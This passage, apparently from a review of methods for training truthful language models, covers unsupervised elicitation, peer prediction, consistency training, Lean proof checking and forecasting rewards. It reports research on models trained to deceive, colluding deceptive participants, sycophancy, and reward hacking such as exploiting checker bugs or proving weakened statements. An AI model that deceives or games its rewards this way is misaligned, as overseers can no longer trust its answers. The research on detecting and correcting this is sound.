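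They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from ICM's labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored it as high on average as an assistant trained with human labels, but lower on mathematics and code.

Most of ICM's success comes from mutual prediction. Without the check for contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task the search almost always gave every item the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

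ICM can only find a pattern that the model already associates with the question. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

People who run surveys also often want honest answers that they can't check. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) pays respondents more for an answer that is more common than the respondents as a group predicted. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a method descended from it for language models. The newer method is a form of peer prediction, which rewards an answer if it helps someone predict other participants' answers.

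Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The expert's own predictions earn a logarithmic score, which is proper. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the rewards.

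The reward should favour informed answers because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who made a mistake on it can't easily predict the correct solution.

A theorem from earlier work guarantees that honesty pays under one demanding condition: all participants and experts must start with the same beliefs about how everyone's private answers are related. If so, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher expected reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different starting beliefs. It requires that these beliefs come from the same population and don't differ without limit, and that the numbers of participants and experts each reach at least

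(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

Here I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far starting beliefs differ, and A is the number of possible answers. The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, lying gains at most ε. For a question with four possible answers, I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts.

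The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so it tests whether the method works far outside the conditions the theorem covers. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then had four copies answer questions from 85 subjects and told one of the copies to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, a model with 0.135 billion parameters. For each question, they took the answers that earned the highest and lowest rewards and trained the fine-tuned Llama to prefer the higher-reward answer. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

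A very weak model can therefore help restore truthful answers in a much stronger one. But the stronger model could already answer the questions before the researchers trained it to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction can correct a model's original mistakes. The theorem doesn't guarantee this either, because it concerns honest reports of private answers. Participants who all sincerely believe a myth would be rewarded for repeating it.

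The rewards also track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. Across groups of questions, the correlation between reward and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Mathematical answers share steps that help predict one another, which isolated facts may lack.

Participants who lie in a similar way can also defeat the method. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones whenever at least half of the four participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest answers still scored higher when half were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

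### Coherence as a preference for simple hypotheses

It may seem surprising that a model can improve without new information. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain this by defining the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to write down the answers in the most efficient code based on those probabilities. Answers that follow from a few shared principles need fewer bits than unrelated ones, so maximising coherence means preferring the simplest hypothesis. ICM uses a similar score, but predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

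Their example is about which sauce a person puts on burgers and which on chips. The probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%. The remaining 70% is split equally among four other combinations, at 17.5% each, and one of these is mustard on the burger and ketchup on the chips. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, at 1.74 bits compared with 2.51 for each of the others. But mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on the burger (35% to 30%), and so is ketchup on the chips. Guessing mustard and ketchup would therefore get an average of 0.7 answers right out of two, compared with 0.6 for guessing mayonnaise twice. So the most coherent answers don't always have the fewest expected errors, even if all the probabilities are correct.

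Simplicity is evidence of accuracy when the answers also fit some correct labels. If a set of answers takes B bits to describe, and N randomly chosen questions have correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ,

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labelled ones| ≤ √((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits, and by at most 32 points for answers that take 100 bits. The limit is lower for the shorter answers because a simple rule is less likely to fit the labelled questions by luck.

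In this account, pretraining takes the place of labelled questions in ICM, because the probabilities that define coherence come from the pretrained model and reflect what it learned from its text. The method is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody adds labels at this stage. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimising coherence alone can have the same effect as also fitting the earlier data. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities come closest to the process that produces the correct answers, but they note that a method with the best lower bound need not be the most accurate in practice.

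They also tried the idea on a 1-billion-parameter model, which answered 100 mathematics problems and repeatedly revised individual answers after reading some of the others. Accuracy on separate problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. On the original 100, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Revising beyond that round made the answers worse, and finding the best round to stop at would require knowing the correct answers.

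### Coherent falsehoods

False labels can be coherent too. In the earlier set of 1,000 claims, 50 are popular myths. Factual labels and labels that follow popular belief differ only on those 50, and both sets can be free of contradictions. If the pretrained model, after reading the other labels, gives the popular answer a probability of 60% on each myth, the labels that follow popular belief add 50 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 20 points, more to the sum in ICM's score than the factual labels do. If that probability is 40%, the factual labels score higher by the same amount. The result therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In pretraining, Krestnikov's small models showed no clear preference for correct solutions over a consistent false rule.

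Qiu and colleagues reply that most conspiracy theories contradict much of what the model has read, so they take more information to describe, and that new observations can expose inconsistencies nobody had noticed. This is a good answer for falsehoods that conflict with the rest of the training text, but it doesn't help with myths that the text rarely contradicts. They also accept that the available information may not single out one best set of beliefs.

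In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily methods pick up other patterns instead of truth. They used CCS, several other probes and a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled statements, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger.

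In the mathematics test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably more prominent to the model than the punctuation or tense.

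The methods failed more clearly on political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Every method's labels matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was left-wing, and almost every method's labels still did when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. A developer without labels would have received a consistent classification of political leaning rather than truth.

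Unbalanced training data caused problems less consistently. Compared with training on an even mixture of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, CCS did about as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones, but significantly worse when trained only on correct ones. In another test, the methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers achieved an AUROC above 0.75, scoring 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

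The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what the law should be, which have no agreed factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. To measure this, the researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

This is close to 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without access to correct labels scored below 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

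Combining many probes, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. The study didn't test peer prediction or models that reason before they answer, so other methods may do better. But a developer would use unsupervised elicitation when there are no correct labels, and without them a failure like the one with PolitiFact could go unnoticed.

### When consistency makes a fault worse

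Training for consistency can also strengthen a model's faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to have a particular fault, then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself, for example across prompts or answer formats. To test for sycophancy, they had users propose wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

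Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of 175 runs, and broad harmful behaviour that had developed from narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice, fell in 72% of 160 runs. The method that made internal states match with and without a misleading cue had the most uneven effect, reducing reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raising sycophancy by 19.

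This is probably because a sycophantic model gives similar replies each time, while models exploit scoring flaws in many different ways, so selecting for consistency reinforces sycophancy and discourages the exploits. In a control experiment, models trained on a single answer of their own, with no selection for consistency, also exploited scoring flaws less but did not become more sycophantic.

The effect depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no effect in versions already trained on human feedback. Africa and Mani note that in earlier studies, it reduced sycophancy in models that were not sycophantic to begin with. Both the increase and the reduction reinforced the model's usual behaviour.

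### Measuring truth-seeking by its failures

A model can hold consistent beliefs and still be unable to correct them. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report on preliminary research, illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. Asked about Copernicus, it might honestly answer that the Earth doesn't move, because its training text supports that. A truth-seeking chatbot would give more weight to astronomical observations and compare how well each theory predicts new ones.

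Since the researchers had no general test for truth-seeking, they tried to measure seven ways of failing at it:

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding confusion, avoiding unacceptable conclusions, or repeating common wisdom (three failures) | Ratings by a language model, which had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's first opinion predicts how it will change its mind |
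| Sycophancy while reasoning | Whether a user's support for a wrong answer makes the model reason worse |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from answers to other questions |
| Claims too vague to disprove | How much an answer helps another model predict search results; this measure failed |

The test for confirmation bias needs no answer key. If a model expects that further thought will raise its confidence in a claim from 70% to 80%, it should say 80% already. Its average confidence after reasoning should therefore equal its confidence before:

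E(confidence after | confidence before) = confidence before

Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose that claims starting at 70% confidence end at 80% on average, and claims starting at 30% end at 20%. The starting confidence then predicts the direction of the change, so reasoning is entrenching the model's initial beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) found this pattern across several families of models, in forecasting, online debates and reviews of academic papers. Where correct answers were available, as in forecasting, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. However, a model whose confidence never changed would also pass the test, so passing is not evidence that a model's beliefs are true.

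The measures also had little in common. Training models on one measure was useless or harmful to their results on another about half the time. Training on the outcomes of forecasts made models more consistent, but training on consistency did not make their forecasts more accurate.

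## Training against proofs, program tests and later events

Comparing a model's answers with one another cannot expose a falsehood that fits them all. For some claims, developers can use a verifier instead, meaning a procedure that checks an answer without asking for anyone's opinion. The main ones are proof checkers, program tests and the outcomes of later events, and each leaves something unchecked:

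| Verifier | What goes in | What it checks | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Whether every step obeys the rules of logic | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Program tests | A program, and inputs with expected outputs | Whether the outputs match | The program gives the expected outputs on those inputs | How it behaves on other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
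| Later event | A probability and, once known, the outcome | How close they are | Over many forecasts, how accurate and calibrated the forecaster is | Whether any single probability was reasonable |

### How a proof checker's verdict becomes a reward

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that a proof which passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

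To use this in training, a developer gives a model a formal statement and asks for a proof. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes many attempts at one problem, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then gives each attempt a weight:

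weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 1 of 32 attempts passes. The average reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174, so the successful proof gets a weight of 5.57 and each failure gets −0.18. Training makes the steps of the successful proof much more probable and those of the failures slightly less probable. If all 32 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training.

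An argument with a gap does not earn this reward, however convincing it sounds. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), by the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, describes the discovery of such a gap. Fukui had written a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested formalising it in Lean. AI coding agents wrote most of the code, and Lean confirmed every step except the last, which depended on a claim that the manuscript had never proved.

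A developer still has to rule out shortcuts. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and users can add their own axioms, so the check must reject proofs that rely on either. The kernel can also contain bugs, such as one that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Reinforcement learning would reward a model for exploiting such a bug, which is a good reason to check proofs with several independently written kernels.

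### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Buzzard uses a version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement.

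A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still unproved when Karazoupis (2026) used it as a test case in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Karazoupis deliberately misstated it, using the fact that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 gives 0. Under the altered statement, 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one of the 999,998 even numbers in a separate test.

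The difficulty of a theorem provides some evidence about whether it has been stated correctly. Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considered the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable, since most mistakes in a long list of groups would make the theorem false and so unprovable. But a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

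If a model in training writes the statement as well as the proof, it is more likely to prove something weaker than intended, because weak statements are easier to prove and so earn more reward. People need to fix the statement in advance or audit it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such an audit for a proof that language models had written. The team and an author of the original paper traced every definition in the main theorem down to Lean's basic terms to rule out weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions.

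How much of this work remains depends on the theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to Fukui, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. They could be confident about what it proved because it used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis.

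Another of the autumn's results, OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, had no agreed formal statement. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, so the hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced.

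OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. Earlier in November, Douglas and colleagues had described their main task as comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A checker that output only "pass" would not have revealed the gap they found.

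A published paper and its Lean code can also differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

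Even when a theorem is stated correctly, checking its formal proof does not check the explanation in ordinary language. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. A correctly stated theorem with a valid Lean proof still stands, but training a model to write such proofs does not directly guarantee anything about the explanations it writes for people.

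DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof. They consider OpenAI's 722 papers a kind of pollution because nobody has time to do this for them. This is a serious objection to treating a certified theorem as finished mathematics, but a weaker one to using proofs to train models, because a theorem can be true before anyone understands why.

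### Programs that pass their tests

Developers can reward a model for code in much the same way, by running each program on test cases. But unlike a proof, which covers every case its statement mentions, tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. For example, a leap-year program that accepts every year divisible by 4 would pass tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025 but wrongly accept 2100.

Adding tests helps more slowly than one might expect. If a program is wrong on a fraction f of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

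(1 − f)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 50 random tests 61% of the time, and 300 random tests 5% of the time. Tests that people write aren't random, and may all miss the same unusual case. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing only the two easiest tests, people accepted more faulty programs from the models after training than before.

Correct programs can also fail tests, for example when a test requires the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the task description. SWE-bench Verified, once the leading benchmark for AI coding, gave models real problems from open-source projects and ran tests on their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

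These mistakes are systematic, so rerunning the tests does not average them out. If a test rejects every solution that lacks the unmentioned error message, a model trained on it learns to guess what the test's author wanted. The reward then depends on a person's expectations, even though a computer calculates it.

A machine-checked proof about a program can cover far more inputs than tests can. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs before the proof could succeed. Similar work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

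The proofs establish only the properties they state. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a program could still calculate the wrong answer, or fail on a larger input. Someone has to decide which properties matter, just as someone has to decide what a theorem should say.

### Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

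Proofs and tests do not reach most claims about the world, but many events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters:

1. They took a collection of news articles and removed everything published after a chosen date.
2. From the remaining articles, they generated a yes-or-no question about something that would happen later.
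3. The model read the earlier information, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. It did this four times.
4. Another language model, which the training did not change, read later news and determined what had happened.
5. Each forecast earned a logarithmic score, and GRPO reinforced the forecasts that did better than the average of the four.

All the events happened after the period covered by Qwen's pretraining, so the model could not remember the outcomes. The researchers trained it on 5,120 questions, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score (lower is better) improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 questions generated like those in training, its Brier score improved by 19%.

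The model's initial score was poor, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. It may also have improved partly by learning to favour "no". About 70% of questions on Metaculus end in "no", and if the 293 questions were typical, a forecaster who always gave a 30% chance of "yes" would score 0.21. The trained model did better than that. A model from the same family, seven times its size but without this training, scored 0.211.

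This method still relies on a language model to read the news correctly. But unlike a judge giving a second opinion on the same evidence, that model has information the forecaster lacked. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions whose outcome was unclear.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, their system collected about 500 questions due to be settled the next day, such as whether Dallas would reach a certain temperature. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated a Brier reward and updated the models. Answers cannot leak, because none exist when the model makes its forecast. Over eight days, the accuracy and calibration of three small models generally improved.

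Over five days, the system failed to retrieve an average of 35.65% of outcomes on time and discarded those questions. Some sources published late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding these questions could distort what a model learns. If sources report "yes" outcomes immediately and "no" outcomes slowly, the remaining questions will make events seem more likely than they are.

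### What a single outcome can teach

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a particular probability was right. In Levy's example of a die, the best forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. Proper scoring rules favour the right probability only on average.

A calculation shows how many questions this average can require. Suppose that some type of event happens 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When the event happens, the better forecaster's Brier loss is lower by 0.07. When it doesn't, the loss is higher by 0.13. The average advantage is

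0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.092, so the expected advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions.

A forecast can also score well despite bad reasoning. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a trained agent predicting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. Although the forecast date was 11 June 2026, the agent searched for positions from the 2024 election campaign and considered what Trump would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%, no meeting took place, and its Brier loss was only 0.04. Over thousands of training questions, relying on outdated evidence should reduce an agent's reward, but a lucky outcome like this could reinforce the habit.

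Levy's solution was to train on prediction market prices instead of outcomes. In such a market, people trade shares that pay 100 cents if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Training on prices removes most of the noise and makes learning faster. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model of the time. But the price is the traders' collective opinion, so training on it brings back the original problem with labels.

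The details of the training algorithm matter too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that the division by the standard deviation in GRPO can push forecasts away from the right probability. Suppose that an event is 70% likely on the available evidence, and that the scores of the model's various forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1 if it happens and 0.2 if it does not. The division changes the weight of each outcome, so that training pushes the model towards

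(0.7/0.1) / (0.7/0.1 + 0.3/0.2) = 82%

For proofs that either pass or fail, the division still gives every success a positive weight and every failure a negative one. For probabilities, it can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Ye and colleagues found that it made the probabilities worse while barely changing how often the model's top choice was right. They left it out, as did Turtel and colleagues.

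They also had their agent forecast each event on several dates before it was settled, searching only the news available by then, so that one outcome could train several forecasts. The agent's errors have two sources, which add up:

total shortfall = loss from evidence it did not find + loss from misjudging the evidence it found

Training improved the Brier score on two benchmarks, lowering it from 0.731 to 0.626 on one and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the other. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, which tends to raise the score. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, respectively.

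### Whether forecasting systems only copy the crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

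The institute acknowledged that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments for different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. *Not So Fast* also objected that systems may copy the market prices they are shown. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

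Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much the systems add to the price. In this table, which gives scores on market questions in August 2026, 100 is perfect:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
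| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, and both beat the price when Dominus tested each one individually. The superforecasters also had access to the price, and their score rests on only 57 market questions. So the objection is right about most systems, but it doesn't show that the best one merely copies the price.

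Other evidence suggests that seeing the market price matters more than training. Afifi and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on 2,113 settled market questions while hiding the prices. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, scored 0.256, and the market's own forecasts scored 0.189. When the researchers showed models the price, the models' scores moved close to the market's, but none reliably beat it.

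Metaculus made a fairer comparison with people by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems could not copy them. The team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the systems did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 1.01 times.

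Market prices are good evidence about what will happen, so a system can reasonably use them. But a system that only copies prices repeats the traders' mistakes, and it is little help on questions that nobody is trading on.

### Correcting the answer key

Many training problems can be checked only against a reference answer that an expert worked out, because no formal proof or future event settles them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. Several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

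This case contradicts the view that a model can only repeat its teachers' opinions. To notice when a model is right and the answer key is wrong, a developer needs a way to check answers that doesn't rely on authority. A calculation can be redone by another method, and anyone with the training can follow each step. If the developer had used the original answer key as a reward without rechecking it, training would have penalised the model for those correct answers.

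A practical way to find errors in the answer key is to recheck every question on which a strong model repeatedly disagrees with it. This is much less work than rechecking everything, but it misses mistakes that the model and the expert share, and the model keeps getting credit for those wrong answers. A sample of the questions on which they agree therefore needs rechecking too.

### Claims beyond the reach of these checks

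Developers leave many claims out of this kind of training. Han and colleagues used a language model to remove questions that public evidence could not settle objectively, and Turtel and colleagues discarded outcomes they could not determine with high confidence. This filtering keeps the reward accurate, but the model receives no feedback on ambiguous cases. Skill on the remaining questions may not carry over to the excluded ones, for the reasons given earlier.

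Some outcomes come too late to use in training. The forecasts in these studies ran from a day to a few months. A claim about how a new school curriculum will affect pupils' earnings at 50 cannot be checked for decades, and by then the model will be out of date. Developers can train on early signs, such as exam results, but then the model learns to predict those signs rather than earnings.

Counterfactual claims have no outcome to observe. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a general European war would have begun if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the summer of 1914. Experiments can answer some related questions. For example, researchers can assign a drug at random to estimate what would have happened, on average, without it.

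With contested values, people disagree about whether there is a fact to check. A model can learn to forecast how a parliament will vote on assisted dying, and the forecast can be checked against the result, but the result doesn't establish whether assisted dying ought to be legal.

Many questions about the past have a true answer that no future event is likely to reveal. For example, Richard III either ordered the deaths of his two nephews in the Tower of London or he didn't. Occasionally a new archive or excavation provides fresh evidence, and a model could estimate beforehand how likely that evidence is to support one account. But for most such questions, the only evidence is in existing records, which someone has to find and judge how far to trust.

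## Judging claims by looking up evidence

A program can do some of this searching itself and compare a claim with the relevant documents it finds. Many earlier fake-news detectors judged a claim from its wording alone. Their results help explain why looking up evidence is necessary.

### Judging from the wording

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements. Editors at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated each one true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire". *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) describes other datasets that were labelled differently. FEVER contains claims written from Wikipedia and marked "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For PHEME, journalists who had followed nine news events marked rumours on Twitter as true or false.

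Wang trained several classifiers on the text of the statements. The best was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common label. Adding details such as the speaker's job, party and record of past ratings raised accuracy to 27.4% when all were included, or about five more statements judged correctly out of 1,283. Adding any one of these details alone lowered accuracy. Six years later, *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements* (2023) still gave 27.4% as the best result its authors knew of.

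The task is difficult partly because the scale is fine, so mistaking "half true" for "mostly true" counts as an error. The statements also leave out the evidence the editors used to rate them. For example, when Donald Trump said that America's gross domestic product was "never below zero", PolitiFact looked up the official figures and found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years.

A detector can score much higher without detecting falsehood if its true and false examples come from different sources. Wang mentions research on fake reviews that combined false reviews by paid writers with genuine ones from TripAdvisor. A classifier could separate these by learning how the paid writers wrote, and then do badly on fake reviews posted on actual sites. Similarly, if a dataset takes its true stories from one group of publishers and its false ones from another, a classifier can learn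 the publishers' style or favourite topics. Garg's text classifiers sorted statements about numbers almost perfectly from wording alone, which shows how strong such clues can be. LIAR has fewer of these clues because all its statements come from one site, which may be one reason the scores were so low.

Style and topic don't help when a true and a false sentence differ by one number. "Growth was below zero 42 times in 68 years" and "Growth was below zero 12 times in 68 years" could have the same speaker, subject and tone. A classifier that uses only those features must give both the same label, so it gets one wrong. To get both right, it needs the actual figure. A large language model may have learned the figure in pretraining, but not if it is obscure or came out after the model's training ended.

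### Adding fact-checkers' articles

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested the same models with and without documents. They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. They measured success by macro F1, which is calculated for each label and then averaged over the six:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

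Precision is how often a model was right when it used a label, and recall is how often it used the label when it should have. A perfect score on either is 1.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when given only a claim and the name of the person who made it. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved OpenAI's models, while Google's rarely found useful sources. When the researchers gave each model the most relevant summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

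Models may not have achieved this large improvement by weighing evidence. The database included PolitiFact's article on the claim being tested, and DeVerna and colleagues formatted each summary to end with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that models can reproduce a trusted source's answer when they have it, which is useful for claims that someone has already checked. To check new claims, a model must be able to work from ordinary documents.

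### How an evidence check works, and where it fails

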